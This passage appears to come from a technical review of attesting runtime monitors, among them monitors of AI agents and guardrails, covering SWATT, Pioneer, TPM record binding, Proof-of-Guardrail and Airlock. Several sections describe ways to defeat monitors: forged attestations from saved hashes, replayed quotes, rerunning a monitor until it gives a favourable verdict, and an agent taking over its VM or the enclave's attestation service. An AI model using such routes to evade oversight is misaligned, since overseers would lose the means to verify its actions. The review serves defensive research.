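Pioneer's sample application was an early test on a monitor. The researchers used Pioneer to protect a program that hashes the operating system kernel's code to check for unauthorised changes. The monitor ran every five seconds and slowed three ordinary tasks by between 1.5% and 3.2%. It detected the only publicly known rootkit (malware that hides an intruder's presence) for that version of the Linux kernel. However, the researchers acknowledged that a malicious kernel could uninstall itself when a challenge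 arrived, and the monitor would then find no trace of it.

The kernel monitor suits Pioneer because it finishes in one short, uninterrupted run and needs no other software. A monitor for an AI agent must run as long as the agent does, and it relies on the operating system to receive tool calls and store records. Pioneer could show that such a monitor started in an approved state, but not that it stayed that way.

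### The 2009 critique and later work

The most prominent criticism came from Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009). In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, they presented two general attacks and specific attacks on SWATT and on schemes based on a related method called Indisputable Code Execution, and carried out all of them on commercially available sensors.

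One general attack uses code compression. Some schemes try to leave no free memory for malicious code, but an attacker can make room by compressing the original program, then decompress each part when the checksum needs it. The other uses return-oriented programming. A rootkit can move its code out of the checked memory before the checksum runs, then chain together pieces of the approved code to bring it back afterwards. Castelluccia and colleagues argued that the schemes would be difficult to fix.

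Two of SWATT's designers, Perrig and van Doorn, published a rebuttal, so it remains disputed how far the attacks apply to the schemes as designed. In *Conqueror*, Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi note that Pioneer does not account for attackers who control a hypervisor, and that researchers had found ways around it. One method exploits the processor's separate caches of address translations for instructions and data. The attacker makes the same address lead to altered code when the processor runs it and to a clean copy when the checksum reads it. Seshadri and colleagues had already described this attack in 2005 and said that their implementation did not defend against it.

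Many researchers then returned to hardware. In *A TPM-enabled Remote Attestation Protocol*, Hu and Jha (2011) cited the difficulty of deploying SWATT and a related scheme as a reason to use a TPM in sensors. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2009 critique, wrote that earlier software techniques "lack concrete security guarantees". They proposed a small hardware addition to protect the key and the measurement code. Researchers have continued to work on software-only methods for devices whose hardware is hard to change. For example, *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, adapted the approach to embedded systems that must meet strict deadlines.

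### Matching defences to levels of compromise

In *RVsec*, Colombo, Curmi and Abela (2024) argue that a monitor deserves stronger protection than the system it watches, and that this is practical because monitors are usually separate from the rest of the system. Mifsud summarises the five levels of compromise in their scheme and the defence for each.

| Level of compromise | What happens in the system | Defence |
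|---|---|---|
| None | Normal behaviour, perhaps with bugs | Monitors that check whether the system works correctly |
| Malicious behaviour | Abnormal performance | Monitors for performance and security |
| Access without special privileges | Abnormal behaviour in ordinary programs | Isolation of the monitor and access control |
| Privileged access | Abnormal behaviour with elevated privileges | Attestation of the monitor's code |
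| Compromised monitor | The attacker has taken over completely | Tamper-evident logging |

RVsec assumes that the cryptographic keys stay safe even if an attacker with privileged access controls all of the software. A hardware security module (HSM), which stores keys and uses them without releasing them, can provide this protection. *Towards a Comprehensive Solution for Secure Cryptographic Protocol Execution* (Colombo and Vella, 2020) had earlier proposed adding HSMs to ordinary machines instead of switching to specialised TEE hardware.

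### An attested Java monitor

Mifsud built and tested the code-attestation layer of RVsec for a 2025 undergraduate dissertation. The work is an unusually direct test of attesting a runtime monitor, but the prototype is small. The monitor watches a group chat application designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The LARVA tool generated the monitor from a formal description of how the application should behave.

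In this design, ordinary software on the monitored machine takes the measurements, as in SWATT and Pioneer. The design also assumes an HSM for the key, so it is not entirely software-only.

The first problem was to find something stable to measure. The machine code of a running program can vary with compiler optimisations and with the random placement of code in memory. Mifsud therefore measures Java bytecode, which varies less. Bytecode is an intermediate form of the program that Java's runtime interprets or translates into machine code.

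Two features of Java still complicate measurement. The runtime loads each class, a unit of Java code, only when the program first needs it, so a measurement could miss classes that have not loaded yet. The prototype therefore loads a fixed list of the monitor's classes before measuring. Bytecode can also contain debugging details, such as line numbers, that differ between builds without affecting what the program does. The prototype removes these details, a step called normalisation, so they do not cause false alarms.

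Each check then proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier, a separate Python program, sends a 16-byte nonce.
2. An attestation agent in the same Java runtime as the monitor collects and normalises the bytecode of every loaded class. This agent is an ordinary program with no AI in it.
3. It computes a SHA-256 hash $h_i$ of each class, then hashes the nonce and all the class hashes together:

$$H = \text{SHA-256}(\text{nonce} \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n).$$

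4. In the design, the HSM uses a key shared with the verifier to compute a message authentication code from $H$.
5. The verifier receives $H$ and the code, recomputes both from its stored reference hashes, and checks whether the answer arrived within a time limit. It can also reject an answer that arrives suspiciously fast.

The measured classes include the attestation code, so changing that code should also change $H$. Under the threat model, the attacker fully controls the machine's software and the network but has no physical access to the hardware.

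Mifsud tried nine attacks, and the verifier rejected the answer in every case.

| Attack | What Mifsud did | What should give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sent an old answer again | The nonce |
| Precomputation | Prepared an answer before the challenge | The nonce |
| Altered authentication code | Changed the code on a valid answer | The authentication check |
| Delay | Answered after the limit | The clock |
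| Small change to the monitor | Changed a number in one instruction from 13 to 14 | A class hash |
| Change to the attestation code | Inserted an instruction that does nothing | A class hash |
| Disabled monitor | Made the method that processes events return immediately | A class hash |
| Broken class | Changed one byte so that the class was malformed | A class hash |
| Extra class | Loaded an unexpected class into memory | An additional hash |

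The disabled monitor matters most in practice, because it would have kept running without detecting anything. The other code changes show that normalisation does not hide even tiny modifications. But in these five tests the attestation agent reported the altered code truthfully, so the cryptographic hash was expected to change.

The verifier also ran on the same machine as the monitor, so the tests provide little evidence about time limits over a real network. Mifsud reports one outcome per attack, but not the number of repetitions or the false alarm rate.

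### What the checks cost

Mifsud measured processor use every second for 15 seconds and averaged four runs. The monitor used 7.99% of one processor core without attestation and 82.12% with it. Across the machine's 16 cores, use rose from 0.50% to 5.13%. Mifsud does not report how often the verifier sent challenges during these runs, so it is unknown how much processor time a single check takes. A firm that checks once an hour might hardly notice the extra load.

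To reduce the overhead, Mifsud borrowed SWATT's pseudorandom selection. The nonce determines which of the 330 loaded classes the agent measures each round, and the verifier makes the same selection. The last column below, calculated from the sample sizes, shows the expected number of rounds before the sample includes a single class that an intruder has permanently altered.

| Classes measured per round | Use of one core | Rounds to cover all classes (Mifsud's estimate) | Average rounds to catch one altered class |
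|---|---|---|---|
| 83 (25%) | 52.50% | 25 | 4 |
| 165 (50%) | 77.32% | 13 | 2 |
| 248 (75%) | 81.32% | 9 | 1.3 |
| 330 (100%, with the selection step) | 95.57% | 1 | 1 |

Only the smallest sample brings the figure well below the 82.12% for an ordinary full check. The figure for measuring three-quarters of the classes is almost as high as for measuring them all.

The estimates for full coverage come from the coupon collector's formula, which gives about 2,104 selections for 330 classes. Mifsud divides this by the number of classes per round. This overestimates the number of rounds, because the formula allows the same class to be selected twice within a round and the prototype does not. The correct averages are about 22.5, 9.7 and 5.1 rounds.

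Full coverage is also a stricter goal than detection. With the smallest sample, an intruder who alters one class has about a 6% chance of going undetected for ten rounds, assuming the agent reports truthfully. But a privileged intruder can see the nonce when it arrives, work out whether the altered class is in the sample, and let the check run normally if it is not.

### A clean list of hashes could defeat the check

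The HSM prevents an intruder from copying the key, but it authenticates whatever value of $H$ the attestation agent sends, without reading the monitor's memory. Mifsud's threat model places the HSM out of the attacker's reach but allows the attacker to change the agent, which has to be able to send values to the HSM.

Suppose an intruder takes over the server in the invoice case and, before changing anything, saves the 330 class hashes, about 10 kilobytes in total. The intruder then disables the monitor and replaces the attestation agent with a program that uses the saved list. When a nonce arrives, this program hashes it together with the 330 saved values and has the HSM authenticate the result. The response is exactly what the verifier expects. Including the attestation code among the measured classes does not prevent this, because its original hash is on the saved list too.

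Timing checks cannot rule out this forgery. In SWATT and Pioneer, forging an answer is supposed to take longer than computing an honest one. Here forging is faster, because the honest agent has to collect, normalise and hash 330 classes before it can combine the results, while the intruder only has to combine them. The forgery therefore meets any upper time limit that an honest answer can meet. If the verifier also sets a lower limit, the intruder can wait before replying.

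None of the nine tests covers this attack. The precomputation test comes closest, but in that test the whole answer was ready before the nonce existed. In this attack, the intruder prepares only the class hashes in advance, then combines them with the fresh nonce.

Mifsud reports no numerical time limits. The chapters on the prototype and its evaluation do not mention the HSM, so the tests do not show how it would respond to requests from altered software. The results support a narrower conclusion than the dissertation's, namely that the verifier detects changes to the monitor as long as the attestation agent keeps sending accurate reports.

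The design could include the nonce in the hash of each class, so that a saved list of hashes would not be enough. An intruder could then save the original bytecode and hash that. Timing could expose this only if working from the copy took measurably longer than an honest check. Pioneer achieved a measurable difference of half a millisecond by turning off interrupts and fitting its code into the processor's cache, but a Java runtime offers far less control over timing.

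Protecting the measurement process as well as the key is more dependable. In the standard form of attestation that Joia Neto and colleagues describe, the root of trust itself reads the program memory and computes the authenticated report from the memory's contents and the challenge, so untrusted software cannot supply a saved hash. An HSM that only authenticates values from the monitored machine cannot provide this protection, however well it secures the key.

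## Experiments that tie each record to an attested platform

Even if the hardware measures the monitor itself, the quote about the machine is not automatically linked to the monitor's record about the agent. In the invoice case, the auditor in April has a valid quote from 14:00 on 3 March and a correctly signed record of the 14:02 tool call, but neither file refers to the other. Another program could have written the record, so the auditor needs a value in one file that ties it to the other.

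### Binding the record or binding a key

Software that requests a quote from a TPM can supply a few dozen bytes, called qualifying data, which the chip signs along with the register values. Normally these bytes hold only the verifier's nonce. To bind a record, the monitor adds the record's hash:

$$\text{quote} = \text{Sign}(\text{registers},\; H(\text{record}) \,\|\, \text{nonce}).$$

The verifier hashes the record it received, joins the hash to the nonce it sent, and compares the result with the signed bytes. A changed record gives a different hash, an old quote contains a different nonce, and an altered monitor gives different register values. The method also works in a confidential VM, where a SHA-256 hash and a 32-byte nonce fill the 64-byte field in AMD's attestation report.

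The testing firm could send a nonce for every record, or the monitor could reuse the hourly one. A quote that covers the 14:02 record and includes the 14:00 nonce must have been made after 14:00. If the monitor also sends the quote to the firm at once, the firm knows the quote was made between 14:00 and the time it arrived.

Attesting a signing key once is faster than quoting every record. The monitor generates the key inside its protected environment when it starts, puts a hash of the public key in one quote, and then signs every record with the key. Quoting every record would occupy the TPM for 10 seconds of each minute, assuming 20 tool calls a minute and half a second per signature, the speed Parno reported for TPMs in 2008. An ordinary processor can make thousands of signatures a second. The monitor could also build a Merkle tree of each minute's records and request one quote over the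 root.

Unlike a quote, a signature with an attested key provides no new evidence about the platform. Suppose the firm attests the key on 1 March and the company loads an altered rule file at noon on 3 March. If the operating system measures rule files, a quote over the 14:02 record reveals the change, but a signature with the attested key does not. Hourly quotes that also cover the key would reveal it by 13:00.

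Either method fails if the wrong program can use the hardware. A TPM signs any qualifying data from any program that has permission to use its attestation key. An administrator with that permission could write a false record of the 14:02 call and get a genuine quote over it. The registers would look normal if nothing had measured the administrator's program. In a TEE, this forgery is harder because only software inside the protected environment can request a report with that environment's measurement.

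### Sokolov's four cases

Sokolov (2026) used an emulated TPM to test the binding of signed records to an attested platform. Each record, which the paper calls an action evidence package, contains the action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. Hashes link each package to earlier ones.

Each package receives two separate verdicts. The authorisation verdict is based on the package and the operator's policy, and is Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. The platform verdict is based on the quote, and is Attested, Contested or Expired. Of the nine possible combinations, Sokolov considers Authorised with Contested the most interesting failure, because the record looks in order but the hardware does not match the operator's claim about the platform.

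The experiment ran on one workstation. A simulated boot put measurements into four registers, one of which held a value representing the AI model. The qualifying data contained the appraiser's nonce and a hash of the outcome.

| What changed | What the check found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Signature, nonce and registers all correct | Attested |
| A different value for the model | Registers differ from the reference | Contested |
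| An old quote, presented against a new nonce | Signed bytes differ from the expected ones | Expired |
| A forged outcome, presented with a genuine quote | Signed bytes differ from the expected ones | Rejected, with no platform verdict |

These results follow from how hashes and signatures work, so the run mainly shows that an engineer can assemble the scheme from existing tools. Sokolov acknowledges the experiment's other limits. The emulator is ordinary software, so it gives no hardware guarantee. The appraiser was a small stand-in that did not check whether the signing key belonged to a genuine chip. The record was synthetic and authorised by construction, so only three of the nine combinations occurred. The model's "measurement" was a labelled hash, not the hash of a model file. The experiment therefore skipped a hard part of attesting a language-model monitor, which is making sure that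 the hashed file is the one that produced the verdict.

### The same design with a real verifier

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) replaced the stand-in with Veraison, an open-source verifier built for the RATS architecture. This time the experiment put the outcome's hash in a register and only the nonce in the qualifying data. Veraison accepted the good quote and rejected two others, one taken after the outcome was swapped and one with a single byte changed. For the swapped outcome, it rated the executables at 33, which is only a warning in AR4SI, but rejected the evidence as a whole. An auditor should therefore read the overall status as well as the individual ratings.

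In a replay test, Veraison accepted a TPM quote from an earlier session. It sent a new nonce for each session and repeated it in the signed result, but the component that appraised the quote never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote. The company in the invoice case could therefore have answered every challenge with one saved quote, and each result would still have shown the testing firm's latest nonce.

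Sokolov read the source code of five such components. The two for TPMs skipped the comparison, while the three for other platforms, including AMD's confidential VMs, made it. The fix adds one line that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy that compares the two nonces. With both in place, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a later one. Sokolov reported the fault on 28 June 2026. A contributor's change of 10 July, which a maintainer approved, passes the nonce on and adds replay tests, but does not include the comparison policy. An auditor could ask the firm to submit an old quote and confirm that its verifier rejects it.

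In this test, Sokolov knew the outcome beforehand, so the approved register value could include it. Nobody knows in advance what a working agent will do, so the verifier would have to recompute the register from all the records since the last restart, in order, just as it does from the list of loaded files.

The register does, however, make it harder to remove a record. If the monitor extends an empty register with the four records from the earlier hash-chain example, the register ends at 63. With a real hash function, the company could change this to the value for a log with one record missing only by restarting the server and extending the register with the other three again. A hash in the qualifying data doesn't change the register, so the company could discard an embarrassing record along with its quote.

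### The draft, and where the recorder sits

Sokolov (2026) also submitted the design to the IETF as an individual draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*. The RATS working group has not adopted it, and in the revision of 18 August 2026 Sokolov asks the group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea. The draft proposes claims for an EAT token, including an identifier for the action and hashes of the authorisation, the request, the outcome and the platform's attestation evidence. The claim names are provisional, and the draft does not yet define a complete profile.

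If a system claims to detect forged outcomes, the draft requires the quote to cover the outcome. Including the quote's hash in the record isn't enough, because a forger can write any record around a genuine quote. A record can contain the hash of a quote that covers it only if the quote covers just part of the record, such as the outcome. If the quote covered the whole record, each would have to exist before the other.

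Sokolov also lists six test cases for future implementations. In one, someone pairs an action with the wrong authorisation or reuses the identifier of a completed action. Suppose a manager approves one payment of up to €5,000 to a named supplier, and the company presents that approval for two payments. The platform check may pass both times, but the company's authorisation policy should reject the second payment. The Veraison run did not include this case.

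Two warnings in the draft matter for the invoice case. First, the experiment bound a hash of the outcome but not the key that signs the records, so a program with a copy of that key and access to the TPM could still forge a record that passes. Second, hashing does not hide guessable details. If a published hash covers only a supplier's name and an amount, 500 possible suppliers and a million possible amounts make 500 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

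Under the draft, the request's hash should describe the request at the point where it can take effect. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts the recorder at that point, in a separate component that signs every call that needs a credential and writes a record as it signs or refuses. An agent that bypasses the component has no valid signature, so its call fails. Each signature also carries the latest value of the component's hash chain, which gives every outside service an anchor for the chain. Editing a local file needs no credential, so the component can only record what the agent's own software reports, and it labels those records as reported by that software. An administrator can stop the component, but that also stops the signed signal it sends regularly.

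This would protect the 14:02 record only if the database of bank details required such a signature. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives the call instead signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and submits it to a transparency log. That works well for the bank's payments, but not for a database that the company runs itself.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

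A quote can cover a verdict that nobody can reproduce. Sokolov notes that the binding commits the monitor to a finished outcome, whether or not the model chose its words at random. However, random sampling rules out another check, where an outsider reruns the same model on the same input and compares the answers. Suppose a language-model monitor would call the 14:02 request suspicious with probability 0.7 and normal with probability 0.3. An honest rerun agrees with the original verdict with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the auditor learns little from a disagreement.

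A dishonest company can exploit this by running the approved monitor repeatedly on the same transcript and keeping only a "normal" verdict, along with its genuine quote. In five runs, the chance of at least one "normal" is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The extra runs would be revealed if a register accumulated every verdict, or if the measured program assigned serial numbers that the company could not reset.

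To make verdicts reproducible, the monitor would have to measure the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator at the start of each answer. The seed, the number that initialises the generator, is enough only if the software resets the generator each time and always uses the same algorithm. The rerun also needs the same numerical software and hardware, because a different setup may add numbers in a different order, and rounding can then change the sum. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Sokolov used a fixed outcome, so the experiment did not test any of this.

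### Attesting how well a model performs

An attested verdict is of limited use if the auditor does not know how often the model is wrong. Developers usually publish a model's accuracy in a document called a model card, and readers have to trust the figure. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built *Laminator*, a system that attests test results. A program inside an SGX enclave tests the model, then signs the accuracy with hashes of the model and the test data, so the developer cannot invent the figure or secretly substitute easier test data.

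The same system can sign hashes of a single input, the model and its output. The auditor can then connect two attestations through the model's hash:

$$\big(h(\text{model}),\, h(\text{test data}),\, \text{accuracy}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(h(\text{model}),\, h(\text{input}),\, h(\text{output})\big).$$

If an independent tester chose the test data, this gives the auditor a test error rate for the exact model that judged the 14:02 call. Duddu and colleagues used models with about 12,000 to 15 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language-model monitor has.

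*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using an Intel confidential VM and an NVIDIA accelerator that can attest to its own configuration. The hardest problem was handling data too large for protected memory. The program reads such data from disk in random order, and the server's owner could swap an item after the program had hashed it but before the program used it. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each item as the program uses it and multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same result in any order. Each hash includes the item's position, so the owner cannot supply item 7 when the program reads item 3.

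This protection can slow processing. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74%. (The paper gives the overhead as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the longer total.) When the collection fitted in memory, attestation added about four seconds to a job of more than five and a half hours. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead for common operations below 11%.

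*PAL\*M* can also attest a reply in a conversation, along with a hash of everything that came before it. A monitor that rereads a growing transcript before each verdict would need this so that an auditor can check how much of the transcript the model had when it classified a particular request as normal.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when the developer will not share the model and the auditor will not share the test questions. An enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and attests to the public key. Both sides check the attestation, then send the model and the test encrypted with that key. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps either side's code from interfering with the result, and publishes the result with hashes of the model and the test. Later, another enclave loads the model, stops if the model's hash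 does not match the published one, and attests to each reply together with the prompt and the test result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use these attestations in court to show that an audited model was driving at the time of an accident.

Their prototype ran on ordinary processors because the enclaves had no access to an accelerator.

| | Enclave | Same model, no enclave | Accelerator, no enclave |
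|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as an accelerator. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for processors without an enclave. The enclave would also be too slow for many live monitors. A verdict of 100 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, would take 54 seconds, so an agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute would need about 18 enclaves to keep up. Schnabl and colleagues expect an accelerator with its own protected mode to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, which *PAL\*M*'s hardware makes plausible.

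All three systems attest a test result or a single reply, and none monitors an agent. If the company never submitted the 14:02 call to the model, there is no reply to attest, however accurate the model is.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for a task closer to monitoring, in which a language model scores a grant application whose author wants a good score. A signed bundle links the original application, a cleaned version without hidden text, the model, the scoring rules and the score. The cleaning happens outside the protected environment, so the grant agency could remove inconvenient passages. But applicants can check the hash of the original against their own copy, and an auditor can compare the original with the cleaned version. A supplier could check an invoice in the same way.

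### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a monitor that can block what an agent does or says. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest a guardrail while an agent is working. They consider a developer who offers an agent as an online service and claims to run a guardrail, but wants to keep the agent's prompts secret. Users cannot check the claim.

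In one system, a wrapper program contains an open-source guardrail. An AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE, measures the wrapper at startup. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave after this measurement, so the measurement does not include the agent. The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy in the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. When a user wants proof, the enclave signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user then builds the wrapper from its public source code and checks that its measurement matches the signed one.

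Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and answers messages on chat platforms. Verification caught a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the attestation in all 100, and a changed reply in all 100. As in Sokolov's experiment, these results were expected given the cryptography. The trials did not include an agent that tried to get around the guardrail.

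| Step | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Reply, in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Reply, in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Making an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. For an agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute, attesting every record would take about two seconds of each minute, so binding each record separately is practical on this hardware. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that Jin and colleagues consider sufficient without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from memory, since the enclave has to keep its whole operating system and software in memory. The bill for a 31-day month would be about $143 instead of $8, still a small expense for a company whose agent handles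 payments.

The content guardrail's wrapper ran in the enclave and sent each text through an outside API to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The agent's own model also ran outside the enclave. The attestation therefore covered the code that sent the texts, but not the model that classified them. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the outside services.

The guardrail also made many mistakes. On unsafe content, its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.54. Out of 100 unsafe texts, it would catch 54 and miss 46, and it would wrongly flag about 38 safe ones along the way. The F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, was

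$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56.$$

Each of the 46 missed texts would come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can test harmful replies on a private copy until some pass, then serve those replies with genuine proofs. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice. They recommend that users accept only guardrails that the research community has tested and considers good, a judgement the proof does not cover.

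The proof also covers only the data in the signed hash. In the demonstration on Telegram, a chat service, the hash covered the agent's reply but not the user's question. Someone could therefore show the reply "Yes, that is safe" under a different question, and the proof would still verify. A monitor's record has the same weakness if the hash covers the verdict but not the tool call it judged.

A more serious risk is that the private agent inside the enclave may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run arbitrary commands there. A small service inside the enclave takes a text and returns an attestation for it. An agent with enough access could send that service a text the guardrail never checked. The resulting proof would still verify, because the measurement covers only the wrapper, which has not changed.

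Jin and colleagues suggest that developers should load only prompts into the enclave, not executable code, and that the wrapper must have no exploitable faults. These conditions are hard to meet with an agent like OpenClaw, because a prompt can tell it to run a command. The measured tools would have to block every command that could reach the attestation service or alter the proxy. Keeping the agent out of the monitor's enclave would remove this route of attack.

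## Experiments that isolate the monitor from the agent in hardware

The guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested shared an enclave with the agent it checked. Sharing an enclave weakens attestation because the hardware measures the environment at launch, before the agent begins work. Suppose the company in the invoice case runs its monitor and agent in one confidential VM, which starts on 1 March with the approved measurement. If the agent takes control of the VM's kernel on 3 March, it can rewrite the monitor in memory. The launch measurement does not change, so the 14:00 quote still passes.

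The agent could also request genuine attestation reports for its own forgeries. Jin and colleagues' private agent could do this if it reached the attestation service. A fresh nonce and an attested signing key don't prevent this, because the agent can answer the nonce and sign with the key.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs agents in small virtual machines and keeps the monitor outside them, on the grounds that code with full rights in the same virtual machine could kill the monitor, starve it of resources or feed it false information.

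### Three places to put the monitor

The simplest alternative is to run the monitor on the same host but outside the agent's virtual machine. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine has no network card, so everything the agent sends out has to pass through controlled exits on the host. The monitor records only what passes through these exits. If the file of bank details is inside the virtual machine, the agent can read it at 14:02 without leaving a record, although sending the details elsewhere would leave one. *Tracekit Box* accepts this limit because an action has to pass through an exit to cause harm outside the virtual machine. As future work, it suggests adding a sensor inside the virtual machine and comparing its records with the host's.

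*Kairos* (2026) also puts the monitor outside the agent's isolated environment and assumes that the agent may be fully hostile. It claims that every effect leaving the environment passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside can observe an effect the monitor refused. These claims hold only if the host is trustworthy. That may be enough for the company, which runs the host, but not for an auditor who suspects the company. A TPM quote would not resolve the auditor's concern, because a TPM does not protect the monitor while it runs.

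If the monitor and the agent share one confidential VM, the administrator can no longer reach the monitor, but the agent now can. Running the monitor in its own confidential VM keeps both out.

| | Same host, outside the agent's VM | Same confidential VM | Separate confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes over its own VM | The monitor is safe while the isolation software holds | The monitor falls too | The monitor is safe while the hardware and firmware hold |
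| If an administrator takes over the host | The monitor falls | The monitor's memory is safe | The monitor's memory is safe |
| What has to work correctly | The host, the isolation software and the monitor | The hardware, the firmware and everything in the VM, including the agent | The hardware, the firmware and the monitor's VM |

Whoever controls the host can still switch the monitor off in any of these arrangements.

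Researchers moved monitors onto separate hardware long before AI agents existed. Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) put a kernel monitor called Copilot on an add-in card with its own processor. The card read the host's memory without help from the host's kernel. It hashed the kernel's code, loaded modules and some important data structures, then compared the hashes with those recorded when administrators believed the machine was uncompromised.

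The card detected all 12 rootkits tested within 30 seconds of installation and slowed the host by less than 1%. It reported over its own link to a separate computer, which could also poll the card regularly so that administrators would notice if an intruder switched off the host. A person still had to judge whether a changed hash came from an intruder or a legitimate change, such as a new driver.

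Copilot took a snapshot of memory every 30 seconds, so by the earlier formula for periodic checks, it would miss a change lasting 10 seconds two times out of three. The snapshots also don't show which requests passed through the machine in between. A monitor that must record every action of an AI agent needs to be placed between the agent and everything the agent can reach.

### Airlock's two confidential VMs

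Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Azure Research built a monitor of this kind, Airlock, and published it in November 2026. It uses two confidential VMs under Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). One holds the agent, its tools and any sub-agents. The other, the monitoring VM, holds the supervisor, the policies, the agent's credentials and the log. The supervisor comes from OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents. The threat model assumes that an adversary may control everything in the agent's VM, including its kernel, and that the host may collude with the agent.

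The agent's VM can access the network and files only through two virtual devices, one for each, and the monitoring VM serves both. When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy, then opens the real connection itself and relays the data.

The agent receives only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved destinations. An agent that reached the network by another route would therefore have no valid credentials.

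The file device carries the agent VM's whole file system, so Airlock can record that the agent opened the file of bank details even if nothing leaves the machine. But the agent's kernel keeps recently read data in its own memory, so repeated reads may never reach the monitoring VM. The agent VM's kernel also supplies the user and process numbers in each request. If the agent controls that kernel, a record can reliably show that something in the agent's VM opened the file, but not which program did.

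### What Airlock's token attests

The separation helps the auditor only if the auditor can check that the agent's VM has no other connection. Each VM has a policy that identifies the other by the hash of its initial state. CCA's trusted firmware compares the two policies with each other and with its own measurements. If they match, it gives the two VMs a region of shared memory that nothing else can access. It also removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host and prevents further sharing. After that, neither the VMs nor the host can change the policies.

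The firmware adds the accepted policy to the monitoring VM's measurements. The attestation token then tells a verifier four things:

- which software the monitoring VM started with;
- which agent VM it is paired with;
- that only these two VMs can use the shared memory;
- that the agent's VM cannot share memory with the host.

This partly solves the problem of false inputs. In an earlier example, the company connected an approved monitor to a harmless script while the real agent worked over another connection. With Airlock's token, the auditor could rule out a second connection from the same VM. The company could still run the real agent on another server, so the bank's own list of payments remains useful. The hash of the agent's VM also covers only its initial state, such as the kernel, not the agent software it later loads from the file system.

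### A ledger tied to the token

Airlock's ledger keeps four kinds of record: the policies in force, each decision about a file, each connection the agent opens, and each connection or address lookup that leaves the monitoring VM. A verifier can therefore compare what the agent requested with what left the device. To save space, the ledger summarises all the reads and writes of an open file in one record. It records where each network connection goes and when it opens and closes. If the bank details were in a database on another server, the 14:02 record would show a connection to that server but not the query.

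The records form a hash chain. By default, the ledger groups them every two seconds and sends a Merkle root of each group to Azure Confidential Ledger, Microsoft's append-only service, which returns a signed receipt. Each entry also contains up to 8 KiB of the records themselves (about 40 records, if each is 200 bytes) and a count of any that did not fit. The ledger writes a record every ten seconds even if nothing happens, so a verifier can tell an idle agent from a stopped ledger.

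The monitoring VM holds back each new encrypted web connection until the outside service has stored a record of it, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups go ahead without waiting.

Azure's service accepts entries from anyone who holds the registered key, so an entry alone does not show which program wrote it. When the monitoring VM boots, it therefore puts a hash of the key's certificate and a hash of an identifier for that boot in its attestation token. The token becomes the first record in the chain, and every entry sent to the outside service includes the same boot identifier. If someone copies a genuine token to the start of a forged chain, the forged entries will have a different key or boot identifier.

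### What survives if the monitoring VM falls

As long as the monitoring VM is not compromised, the agent cannot alter or suppress its records, read the real credentials or use that VM to reach a forbidden destination. The host cannot read or change the traffic between the two VMs. Abdollahi and colleagues also consider an adversary who takes over the monitoring VM and obtains its key. This adversary can add entries to the outside ledger but cannot change or remove existing ones. If the takeover happens at 10:02:00, the records are protected as follows:

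| Record | Protection after the takeover |
|---|---|
| Any record that the outside ledger stored before 10:02:00 | Changes are detectable, and the outside copy survives if it fitted in the entry |
| A new encrypted web connection before 10:02:00 | The same, because the connection waited for its record |
| A file access, unencrypted request or address lookup from the last few seconds before 10:02:00 | None if the outside ledger had not yet stored it |
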